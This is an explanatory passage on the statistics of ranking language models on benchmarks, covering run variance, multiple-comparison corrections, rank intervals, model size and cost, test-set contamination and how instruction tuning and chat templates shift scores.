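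Setting the temperature to zero makes the runs agree, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. In Miller's true-or-false version of the example, a model that answered a question correctly 60% of the time now always gets it right, and one that answered correctly 40% of the time always gets it wrong. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging over repeated runs can't reduce it.

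Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, ran ten open models 20 times each on GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark. The ranking from a single run differed from the ranking over all 20 runs in nine cases, and every reversal involved the same three closely matched models. They also split each model's runs into two groups of ten and compared the groups as if they were different models. Any winner is false, so this is an easy way to check a statistical method.

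Gao and colleagues designed their method for rankings that grow over time. A tester who keeps adding runs and stops when a gap looks significant will report too many false leads. The method keeps the chance of any false lead below 5%, however often the tester checks the results.

The Medmarks table allows a rough version of the same-model check. Two compressed versions of Qwen3 30B Thinking rank 16th and 17th, with win rates of 0.5601 and 0.5591, and the uncompressed model ranks 18th with 0.5587. Compression discards information, so it is unlikely to have made the model better at answering medical questions. The order of the three is almost certainly due to chance.

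### From pairs to rank intervals

Testing every pair of models in a ranking can produce false differences. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, so if all the models were equally good, tests at the 5% level would produce about five false differences on average. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models, and tests without a correction for multiple comparisons produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations.

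The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's correction is slightly less strict. With K tests, it compares the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if the models are equal) with 5% ÷ K, the next smallest with 5% ÷ (K − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

Mandujano Reyes applied both to six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. One of those three was not significant under another defensible analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a cutoff of 0.0033. Pairing cut the standard error of a gap from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but the number of significant pairs before correction stayed at five.

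Some researchers use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false claims among the differences reported and so lets researchers report more differences. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) used it with McNemar's test on zero-shot results. Most pairs of models differed significantly, but models with nearly equal scores did not.

A rank interval turns these pairwise results into a range of places for each model. If rank 1 is best, then

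best possible rank = 1 + number of models that are significantly better

worst possible rank = number of models − number that are significantly worse

In a ranking of 12 models, one with three significantly better and five significantly worse could be anywhere from fourth to seventh.

Suppose a third model, C, gets 995 MedQA questions right. A beats C clearly, with 98 questions that only A got right and 59 that only C did. B and C are too close to separate, at 75 and 66. With Holm's correction, the ranking looks like this:

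| Model | Accuracy (standard error) | Lead over the next model (95% interval) | Possible places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.2% (1.1) | 2.4 points (0.5 to 4.2) | 1 |
| B | 78.9% (1.1) | 0.7 points (−1.1 to 2.5) | 2–3 |
| C | 78.2% (1.2) | | 2–3 |

A comparison of several models may rank only some of them relative to each other. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) used about 55,000 human votes between chatbot replies and found that many apparent differences in rank were not statistically distinguishable. For long prompts, the votes did not establish any order among several of the five models.

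Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, distinguish two guarantees for rank intervals. For a model chosen in advance, an ordinary 95% interval contains the true rank 95% of the time. Someone who picks the leader after seeing the table needs intervals that are all correct at once with 95% probability. These are wider because the correction has to cover every comparison in the table.

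### The MMLU study: which differences count as chance?

Neuhof and Benjamini used their intervals to study the sources of uncertainty in MMLU rankings. They took existing results for 15 models under 100 prompt variants and randomly drew 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, giving 570,000 scored answers per model.

They then tested the same average gaps between models several ways, changing only what they treated as a random sample. When they counted every mark as a separate observation, each model got a single, definite rank. This method treats 100 answers to one question as 100 independent observations, and it supports claims only about these exact questions and prompts.

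One study averaged each model's marks within a subject and treated the 57 subjects as the sample. The models' intervals overlapped, so that, for example, any of three models could have ranked fourth. The ranks were definite when the study instead averaged over subjects and treated the 100 prompts as the sample. To check that this wasn't because there were more prompts than subjects, the study repeated the analysis with 57 prompts and got consistent results. The gaps between models varied much more from subject to subject than from prompt to prompt.

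The same gap can be convincing or not depending on this choice. In an invented example, model A leads model B by two points over 57 subjects of 100 questions each.

| Treated as random | Number | Typical variation in A's lead (standard deviation) | Standard error of the lead | Lead ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 | 1.5 points | 0.15 points | 13.3 |
| Questions | 5,700 | 39 points | 0.52 points | 3.9 |
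| Subjects | 57 | 10 points | 1.32 points | 1.5 |

The lead persists with new prompts and new questions from the same 57 subjects, but it might not persist with a new set of subjects, because A is well ahead in some of the 57 and well behind in others.

The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. For a claim that model A does better on this test however the instruction is worded, the unit is the prompt. For a claim that A does better on more questions of the same kind, such as US medical licensing questions for MedQA, the unit is the question. A claim about a whole field needs subjects, specialties or separate datasets as the unit. MedQA alone provides only one such unit, so we can't estimate from it how much A's lead would vary across medicine. Medmarks has 19 checkable datasets, enough for a rough estimate of that variation.

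The people who built the test chose its subjects, so treating them as a random sample of a field is an assumption. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST. They separate accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and they analysed 22 models on three tests. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

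Within single subjects, Neuhof and Benjamini again found more variation between questions than between prompts. The models fell into several distinct groups in clinical knowledge, but nearly all of them were indistinguishable in virology. The virology ranking is therefore little help in choosing a model. The models may still differ in how much virology they know, because a hundred questions can be too few to detect a gap of several points.

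They also tried removing subjects that don't separate the models, dropping any subject where at least 14 of the 15 models could have been in the top three. This removed 27 subjects, including virology. To avoid using the same evidence twice, they set aside 30% of their allowed error for choosing subjects and left the rest for the final ranking. The filtered ranking is easier to interpret, but it only compares models on the subjects that separate them. A hospital that wants a model for virology should know that the test found no clear winner there, which the filtered ranking doesn't show.

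### What rank would a model get on a new subject?

The rank interval for a model's average across subjects can be narrow even if its rank varies a lot between subjects. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (June 2026), Neuhof and Benjamini therefore predict a model's rank on a subject that the test didn't include.

One procedure builds an interval for a model's rank in a new subject from its rank intervals in the old subjects. It sorts the lower ends and the upper ends of those intervals separately. With N old subjects and an allowed error of α for this step, it takes the lower end in position (N + 1) × α ÷ 2, rounded down, and the upper end in position (N + 1) × (1 − α ÷ 2), rounded up. This works if the new subject comes from the same population as the old ones.

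On MMLU, they built the ranges from 47 subjects and held out the other ten. They set α at 0.5, so each model's range ran from the 12th smallest lower end of its subject intervals to the 36th smallest upper end. The subject intervals allow another 0.05 of error, so the guarantee is only that a model's rank on a new subject falls in its range at least 45% of the time. The ranges met that guarantee on the held-out subjects for every model. In simulations at the same α without ties, the ranges covered the true rank 73% to 99% of the time, so the guarantee is cautious.

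A stronger guarantee makes the range much wider. At 90%, with the same 0.05 for the subject intervals, the range runs from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end of all 47 intervals, so one unusual subject can set either limit. Adding subjects doesn't necessarily narrow it, because the range reflects real differences between subjects. Except for Llama 3 70B Instruct, the models' ranks varied with the subject and were often in the middle.

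An easier approach is to resample the questions many times, record each model's rank, and build intervals from those ranks. This fails when models are tied. In the simulations with ties, these intervals covered the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals built from pairwise tests.

### Differences too small to matter

With enough questions, even a tiny gap between two models becomes statistically significant. A tester can instead test whether one model is better by more than some margin, such as two points. In the MMLU study, a two-point margin made the rank intervals overlap even in the analyses that had given every model a definite rank. On GSM8K, Gao and colleagues' top model, Granite 4.1 8B, was reliably ahead of Phi-4, but by only 0.7 points, so its lead was no longer certified when they required a one-point margin.

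Model A's lead over model B on MedQA has a 95% interval of 0.5 to 4.2 points. The interval excludes a tie but includes leads smaller than one point. Whether one point matters depends on the use and on costs. A hospital might ignore a one-point lead if B is much cheaper.

A tester can also use a margin to show that two models are practically equal, which a failure to find a difference can't do. The whole interval for the gap has to lie within the margin on both sides. The interval for B's lead over C is −1.1 to 2.5 points, so the two would count as practically equal with a margin of three points but not with two. Because the margin can change the result, testers should fix it before seeing the scores, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does.

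### What a table should report

A ranking should give the number of questions, question groups and runs, along with a standard error for each score and the source of variation that error covers. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, Messing (2026) found that typical test software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the standard error of the difference between A and B were 50% too small, correcting it would reduce their z from 2.4 to 1.2.

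One error bar per model isn't enough to judge the gap between two models, because the uncertainty of the gap also depends on how correlated their scores are. Miller recommends also reporting the paired differences, their intervals and the correlation between the models' scores. Rank intervals are more compact for long tables, but the table needs to name the correction for multiple comparisons and any margin used. Neuhof and Benjamini advise printing the scores beside the rank intervals, since ranks don't show how far apart the models are.

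Publishing every model's score on every question would be even more useful, because readers could then compare any two models, choose the unit of analysis that fits the claim, and set a margin that suits the intended use. Mandujano Reyes could run his paired tests because the MMLU-Pro release included each model's answers.

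## What does the ranking mean when models differ in size and training data?

A statistical test can show that one model scores higher than another, but not why. The models in a ranking differ in number of weights and in the amount and content of their training text. The reason for a lead may not matter to someone who only wants to pick a product, but it matters to someone who wants to know which way of building models works better, or whether a good MedQA score will carry over to unpublished questions.

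### Larger models usually score higher

Warner and colleagues sorted the models in Medmarks by size and averaged the win rates within each class:

| Class | Number of weights | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | under 7 billion | 0.373 |
| Small | 7 to 19 billion | 0.455 |
| Medium | 20 to 40 billion | 0.502 |
| Large | over 40 billion, but able to run on one server | 0.546 |
| Closed models | mostly unknown | 0.645 |

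These averages differ slightly from the full ranking, where the five closed models average 0.637, but the pattern is the same. Size matters most on questions of medium difficulty. On the easier questions about medical codes, large models average 94.5% and tiny ones 41.4%. On MedXpertQA, the hardest set, large models average about 29% and tiny ones about 15%.

Many models do better or worse than their size suggests. Qwen3 4B Thinking, a tiny model, has a win rate of 0.489 in the full ranking, which is higher than the average small model's and about the same as Hermes 4 70B's (0.485). Qwen3 14B beats the average medium model, and Qwen3 30B Thinking beats the average large one. IBM's Granite 4.0 models and the Olmo 3 Instruct models do worse than expected for their size.

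*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tried to isolate the effect of size by comparing a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers on 3,076 medical questions. The larger model scored 8.7 points higher on average. Its lead was 10.8 points on MedMCQA but only 1.3 on PubMedQA, probably because PubMedQA supplies the research abstract, so models need less stored knowledge. On the three sets other than PubMedQA, hiding the answer options widened the lead from 10.1 points to 13.4, so multiple-choice scores make small models look closer to large ones than they are.

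This design holds the developer constant but not the release date. OpenAI's smaller model came out 11 months before its larger one, and Meta's nine months before. The three pairs released in the same month differ in published accuracy by 5.7 points on average, and the other three by 11.7. Three pairs of each kind is little evidence, but part of the apparent effect of size probably comes from newer training methods. Age can matter more than size. On MedQA, Qwen 3.5 9B from March 2026 scored 91.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B from July 2024 scored 67.5%.

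### Why the number of weights is a poor yardstick

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their weights into groups and use only a few groups for each token. The total number of weights determines how much memory the model needs, while the number used per token, called active weights, determines how much computing each token takes. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120b has 117 billion weights, of which 5.1 billion are active, while MedGemma 27B uses all 27 billion of its weights for every token. So gpt-oss has more than four times as many weights as MedGemma but uses about a fifth as many per token.

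Two models can rank differently by size depending on whether we count all their weights or only the active ones. As a check on their main result, Nananukul and Kejriwal replaced one developer's flagship with Qwen 3.5 35B, which has 35 billion weights, 3 billion of them active, and compared it with Qwen 3.5 9B. The 35B model does about a third as much computing per token as the 9B model.

Numerical precision also affects how much memory a model of a given size needs. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, but users can compress weights to 8 or 4 bits. In Medmarks, the full version of Qwen3 30B Instruct has a win rate of 0.532. One 8-bit version matches it, and the 4-bit version, which needs about 15 gigabytes for its weights, scores 0.525. A model with 7.5 billion weights at 16 bits needs the same amount of memory, so if memory is the constraint, the two models belong in the same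 size class.

A third problem is that the number of weights says nothing about the amount of training. A common approximation for the computing that goes into a model's first, general training is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model on ten times as much text takes ten times the compute but doesn't change the model's size. Two models with 8 billion weights can therefore differ greatly in training text and compute.

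Many developers of closed models disclose neither size nor compute. Nananukul and Kejriwal had to classify GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus as "larger" based on how their makers market them. When they replaced these two with open models of known size, the larger model's average lead fell from 8.7 points to 7.2.

### Equal size, equal cost or no limits

A reader can rank models within a size class, at a given cost, or with no limits, and each ranking suits a different purpose.

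Ranking models of equal size is useful to someone who has to run the model on particular hardware. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company, for example, needs the best open model that fits on its own machines. The smaller models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested scored from 67.5% to 94.0% on MedQA, while the larger ones were within 5.9 points of one another, so for such a hospital the choice among small models matters more than the lack of a large one. For this purpose, size should be measured as memory use, which depends on numerical precision as well as the number of parameters. A researcher comparing training methods also needs models of equal size, but would want them to have equal training compute too, and outsiders can rarely arrange that.

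A ranking at equal cost suits someone who will ask a great many questions. Cost depends on how much a model writes as well as on its size. By Warner and colleagues' estimates, these five open models cost about the same to run on the checkable sets:

| Model | Size class | Estimated cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120b (medium effort) | Large | $11.02 | 0.577 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Medium | $11.49 | 0.500 |
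| Magistral Small | Medium | $11.16 | 0.475 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Medium | $12.50 | 0.461 |
| Granite 4.0H Tiny | Small | $11.01 | 0.352 |

Qwen3 4B Thinking cost $48.95, more than four times as much as gpt-oss 120b, mostly because it writes long chains of reasoning. So it looks good for its size but poor for its cost. These cost estimates are rough because the team did not have time to tune the serving software for all 61 models.

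Prices for hosted models also distort comparisons. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, 1,000 correct answers cost $0.32 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $3.29 with GPT-5.6 Luna, which was one point more accurate. MedGemma 27B, a much smaller open model, cost $7.69 because the researchers had to buy access from a different provider. The price per correct answer also doesn't reflect the harm done by wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B was the cheapest model at $0.08 per 1,000 correct answers, but it got about a third of the questions wrong.

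A ranking with no limits shows which available system scores highest, regardless of price. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for example, ranked first on the checkable half of Medmarks but cost roughly ten times as much per question as the cheaper closed models. Such a ranking compares finished products. It can't show that Google's training methods are better than OpenAI's, because nobody outside the companies knows what went into either model.

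### What developers disclose about training

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, though the companies and criteria also changed. Training data and training compute were among the least disclosed subjects. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

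Open models are not much better documented. *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documents for 41 releases of open models against 24 criteria. Only two releases met the criterion on the compute used for the final training run. None met the one on overlap between training and test data, including the 14 that came with training code and data or enough information to reproduce them. The criteria are strict, though, and some developers did measure overlap for a few chosen tests.

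Disclosure doesn't reliably improve with time, either. Across 24 pairs of successive releases, the disclosure score fell in 11 and rose in six. Meta's report on the first Llama model named its data sources and their proportions, but its later reports give no equivalent breakdown. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, a 2026 review of OpenAI's models, concludes that incomplete disclosure reduces confidence in comparisons between generations. When a new model beats its predecessor, readers can't tell how much of the gain came from size, more data or data closer to the test.

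### Knowing the field and knowing the test

A domain test should detect some differences in training data. Suppose one model was trained on more infectious disease textbooks than another and can therefore recognize that white blood cells in the urine with no growth on culture suggest chlamydia. If it answers the question about the man back from Cancun correctly, the mark is fair, unless its training data included that very question with the answer A. In that case the test is contaminated, and the mark is little evidence of how the model would do on another patient's case.

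Many cases lie between the two. The model may have been trained on a practice question with the same diagnosis but different details, or on the MedQA training questions. Neither contains the test question, and both teach some real medicine as well as the examiners' habits. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) distinguish "benchmaxxing", training aimed at a test without using its questions, from "benchleaking", where the test's questions enter the training data.

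A model can memorise useful knowledge, as a doctor memorises drug interactions, so memorised text is not in itself a sign of contamination. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, a 2025 study, examined by hand the training text that one model could recall. Much of it was useful, including 118 passages about drugs and 39 about patient care, but some was boilerplate.

### Looking for leaked questions from the outside

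Developers don't publish how much their training data overlaps with test questions, so researchers look for signs of overlap in models' output. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only a question's four options and asked it to reconstruct the question. An LLM judge decided whether the reconstruction matched the original. The two best models succeeded on about a quarter of the questions and the weakest on 9.3%. On average, models scored 88.4% on the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest.

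This is weak evidence of contamination. Four diagnoses can suggest the case behind them, and a better model will guess it more often whether or not it has seen the question. The reconstructions that the judge accepted contained only 18.5% of the original's words on average, which looks more like inference than recall. Easier questions are probably also easier to reconstruct. The accuracy of 81.0% on the remaining questions is more reassuring, since these made up 73% to 91% of the total, depending on the model.

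Qin and colleagues set a much stricter standard. They gave four open base models a few solved examples and a question from one of 20 common tests, then let each model keep writing after its answer, which leads a base model to produce more questions. They checked whether these matched other questions in the same test set that had not been in the prompt. They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, its options or other accompanying text, and the stored answer exactly, apart from capitalization and spacing.

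Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their stored solutions, 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80.1% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. It also reproduced 34.6% of GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, and 6.9% of MMLU. In one HumanEval problem it copied the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and nothing from OpenBookQA or GPQA.

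A model can sometimes reproduce benchmark text without having trained on it. The four models each reproduced 12.6% to 14.4% of WinoGrande, which consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, because a model given one sentence can write the other. Qin and colleagues don't count these matches as evidence of leakage.

They then recomputed every score with the leaked questions marked wrong and the total number of questions unchanged. These are the averages over the 20 tests:

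| Base model | Original average | With leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The penalty drops ERNIE from first to last, but it is deliberately conservative because it assumes that the model could not have answered any leaked question without having seen it. On OpenBookQA, it cuts ERNIE's score from 98.6% to 14.2%. The other three models reproduced none of that test and scored between 88% and 96%, so ERNIE could surely have answered many of the leaked questions without having seen them.

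The published figures allow a fairer estimate. Dividing the adjusted score by the share of questions that did not leak gives ERNIE's accuracy on those questions alone:

| Test | ERNIE on all questions | ERNIE on questions with no match | Best of the other three on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | about 97% | 95.8% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | about 86% | 85.3% |
| GPQA | 59.2% | about 50% | 50.9% |

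By this measure ERNIE is roughly as good as the best of its rivals. Its eight-point lead on GPQA disappears, but it doesn't belong at the bottom. The estimate has weaknesses, since the unmatched questions may be easier or harder than the rest, and some may have leaked into the training data even though the model didn't write them out.

Qin and colleagues used few-shot prompts, as is usual for base models, so their scores are not zero-shot scores. Without the solved examples, leaked questions would still be in a model's weights but would be harder to detect this way, because the model would have less of a pattern to continue. The 20 tests are general, though MMLU and GPQA cover specialised subjects, so Qin and colleagues report no leakage rate for MedQA or any legal exam. Later training can also hide signs of leakage, and most people use instruction-tuned models rather than base models.

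### How much does exposure raise a score?

A model that has memorized a leaked question might have answered it correctly anyway, so finding the leak doesn't show how much it raised the model's score. Measuring that effect requires controlling the model's training data.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tests how seeing the answers in training changes a model's score, using 2,048 groups of database and programming tasks. Each task has four possible values to fill in. The right one depends on an arbitrary link between a code and a value, so a model that has not seen the link can only guess. For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters, which are add-on sets of weights. One learned the links for half of the tasks and the other learned the rest. Every task therefore has a score from an adapter that saw its answer and one from an adapter that did not, so the difference can't come from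 one set of tasks being easier.

| Model and task | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, databases | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, databases | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 |

The gains are reliable but far below the 75 points that perfect recall would have added. They were almost unchanged by rewording, at 3.2 to 10.3 points. When Singh instead changed the structure of the database or the program around the same link, the gains were 2.8 to 5.6 points.

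These numbers can't be used to correct other rankings because they depend on how often the training repeated each link and how strongly Singh applied the adapters, and the effect varied more than threefold between models and tasks. The tasks also differ from domain questions, which a good model can often answer without having seen them. A model that would score 90% on MedQA without a leak can gain at most ten percentage points from one.

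Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied contamination in tests where a model has to write out its answers. They trained small models from scratch, with 34 to 344 million weights, on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Scores barely moved up to about ten copies, but jumped to their ceiling at around 100.

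Scores fell back to practically zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 also removed the gains. It halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40, because one unusual token can divert the model from a memorised solution. Long solutions were affected more than short ones, and training on additional new text weakened the effect.

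In the experiment, 100 copies of the test made up about 2% of the biggest model's training text. In a collection of ten trillion tokens, they would make up about 0.001%. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so it isn't clear how the effect would scale to a commercial model.

The two studies found different effects of rewording, probably in large part because their tasks required different forms of answer. Singh's models had to remember one link and choose among four values, and rewording left that link intact. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to reproduce a whole solution. Multiple-choice questions in medicine or law are more like Singh's tasks, since a model needs only to connect a case with one option, so rewording them may leave much of the advantage in place.

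### New, private and reworded questions

The strongest guarantee that a test didn't leak into a model's training is that it was written after the training ended. This works only if the tester knows when training ended, including any later updates, and if the questions are new rather than copied from old exams. The guarantee is also temporary. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* that new tests are expensive and can leak as soon as they are released. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore propose adding dated questions on a schedule and reporting scores separately for those that appeared after each model's training.

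A model may score lower on new questions because the old ones leaked into its training data or because the new ones are harder. Comparing how far different models fall helps separate these explanations. If all of them lose five points, the new questions are probably harder and the ranking still holds. If one loses fifteen while the others lose five, that model is worth checking for leakage.

Private questions stay off the web, but they aren't necessarily secret from developers. Testing a closed model means sending the questions to the company that runs it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, a 2026 paper on disclosure rules, reports that paid deals for exclusive access to data are beginning to include test sets, which can also weaken secrecy. Keeping a test private also stops outsiders from checking its answer key, and physicists and doctors have found many errors in the keys of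 public tests. Researchers may also avoid a private test. The answers to the MedMCQA test are private, and scores are available only by submitting to its leaderboard, so Nananukul and Kejriwal used 1,000 of its public validation questions instead.

Rewording questions is easy and detects word-for-word memorization, but a model that has learned the link between a case and its answer can still pass. Changing the substance of the task is a stricter test. Qin and colleagues compared models on 89 programming tasks, first in their original form and then with altered requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. The order of the two models stayed the same.

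Some researchers keep the old questions and try to steer a contaminated model away from its memorised answers as it writes. Judging whether this works requires an uncontaminated copy of the same model, which exists in experiments but not for a commercial model. Hou and colleagues add that matching the uncontaminated copy's average accuracy is not enough. If the corrected model solves half the questions 20 points too often and the other half 20 points too rarely, its average equals the uncontaminated copy's even though its accuracy on every question is off by 20 points. A ranking by average accuracy would be correct, but a paired comparison of two models could still be wrong because it depends on which questions each one gets right.

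## What does the ranking mean when models differ in instruction tuning and reasoning?

Two models of the same size, trained on the same text, can score differently if only one has had instruction tuning or reasoning training. Both kinds of training usually raise zero-shot scores, but a higher score after either doesn't show that the model has more medical or legal knowledge.

### What instruction tuning adds

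A model that hasn't seen a solved example can get credit for the question about the man back from Cancun only if it treats the text as a request, chooses one option and writes it in the form the prompt asks for. Instruction tuning trains all three skills, so a tuned model has an advantage over its base model even if the tuning taught it nothing about chlamydia.

In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) tested how much instruction tuning adds to what a base model can already do. They instruction-tuned 90 models from Llama 2 and Mistral base models, then compared the tuned models' zero-shot results with the base models' results when given solved examples. These results were significantly correlated across tasks. Without examples, the base version of Llama 2 13B performed close to chance. The findings suggest that tuning mostly brings out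 abilities the base model already has, though some correlation is expected anyway because hard tasks are hard for both versions.

Solved examples can replace only part of instruction tuning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three examples raised the accuracy of the base version of Gemma 2 9B by 20 to 54 percentage points, but the model still wrote its working in numbered steps at most 22% of the time. A strict scoring program would still reject many of its answers.

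Tuning may even make some facts harder to get out of a model. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) compared a base model that completed sentences with its instruction-tuned version, which answered questions in a chat. The base model scored 0.116 higher overall and did better on every type of fact, even though the tuned model's prompt included examples.

### Chat templates

Developers tune a model on conversations in a fixed layout, called a chat template, which marks where each turn begins and ends. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists the templates of five common models. Qwen2.5 puts special markers around each turn, while DeepSeek 7B Chat uses the plain words "User" and "Assistant". A tester who sends only the question leaves out the signal that a user has asked something and the model should reply.

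Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reran a well-known experiment which had found that adding random, irrelevant documents to a prompt could improve a model's answers. The original study had tested chat models without their templates, asked for answers of at most five tokens and cut replies off at 15. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced the effect under those conditions. When they applied the templates, relaxed the instructions and allowed 100 tokens, accuracy without the random documents rose, and the benefit of adding them shrank or disappeared.

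Base models need prompts without chat markers. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that prompts in chat format made Qwen3-1.7B-Base write gibberish, because the model had not learned what the markers mean. A fair comparison of base and tuned models therefore can't use exactly the same text for both.

The template doesn't always help, even with tuned models. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that it lowered accuracy on all six models tested with one solved example in the prompt. Possibly the example already showed the models what to do, and the template interfered. For a zero-shot ranking of tuned models, the template is the sensible default, but a tester should run any model with a surprisingly low score both with and without it.

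### Prompted answers and likely statements

If tuning mainly teaches models how to answer, it should help less on a test that requires no answer. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, using 95 open models with 0.1 to 104 billion weights and 88,910 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets, one of them on health.

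In the prompted test, each model saw the question and its options and had to reply with a letter. For the other test, a language model turned every option into a statement. A question about what clouds form, for instance, becomes "The type of water formation formed by clouds is" followed by one of the options. The program passes each statement through the model separately and calculates its perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model finds the text. Perplexity uses the same average per token as the cloze format:

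perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

The statement with the lowest perplexity counts as the model's answer. Suppose two statements have four tokens each and differ only in the last. If the model gives every token in the first statement a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. If it gives the last token of the second statement a probability of only 1/32, the perplexity is 4, so the first statement is the model's answer.

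Prompted accuracy rose steeply with model size, while accuracy on statements rose slowly within a fairly narrow range. Small models often did better on statements, but large models did much better when prompted. Tuning had little effect on accuracy on statements, but tuned models began to do better with prompts than with statements at a much smaller size. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that gains in prompted accuracy reflect better answer selection at least as much as better underlying preferences.

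They also ran a control on 51 of the models, scoring the probability of each option after showing the model the question and all the options. These scores rose with size about as steeply as prompted accuracy. The difference between the two tests therefore probably comes from whether the model can see the question and compare the options, as with the letter and cloze formats, and not from whether it has to write a reply.

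Statement likelihood depends on how ordinary a sentence sounds as well as on what the model knows. A false statement in common words can be more probable than a true one in rare words. A long Latin name also lowers the average surprise, whether or not the statement is true, because the rest of the name is easy to predict once the model has read the first piece. Bondielli and colleagues found almost no difference in perplexity between most models' first and second choices. This must be partly because the statements for one question share most of their words, so a small effect of style can decide the answer.

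The test also removes a legitimate skill. A doctor who reaches a diagnosis by ruling out the alternatives is using medical knowledge, and a model that compares four options may be doing something similar. So the gap between the two scores does not measure exactly how much of a ranking comes from test technique.

Evidence from another kind of test also suggests that tuning adds little when a model can't give its answer in the wrong format. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) asked models about statistics of the US population, such as how common diabetes is in different groups. For open models, they read the answers from the probabilities of the option letters. Tuning raised some models' scores and lowered others', and made no substantial difference overall. But the best model averaged only 22 points out of 100 on the simpler tasks with this method,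 so the models may have had little knowledge for tuning to bring out.

### When base models score higher

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, report that base models often beat tuned ones on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations that is also part of Medmarks. These are their zero-shot results in percent, with models told to think step by step:

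| Model | Base | Tuned | Tuned minus base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 42.7 | 30.4 | −12.3 |
| SmolLM 3B | 61.9 | 39.3 | −22.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | 62.1 | 28.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.1 | 56.8 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 70.1 | 60.2 | −9.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.7 | 44.9 | −6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.0 | 65.8 | +2.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 76.2 | 70.1 | −6.1 |

These figures are not ordinary accuracies. Each model had 20 attempts at a question and passed if any of them was right. If the attempts are independent and each is right with probability p, then

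chance of passing = 1 − (1 − p)^20

A model that is right on only 5% of its attempts would pass 64% of the time. Someone who asks it a question once would get a wrong answer 95% of the time.

The base and tuned models also generated their 20 attempts differently. For the base models, the program started replies from different likely first tokens and let the model continue each one, which produces varied replies. The tuned models ran at a temperature of 0.05, so their 20 replies were probably almost identical and amounted to little more than one try.

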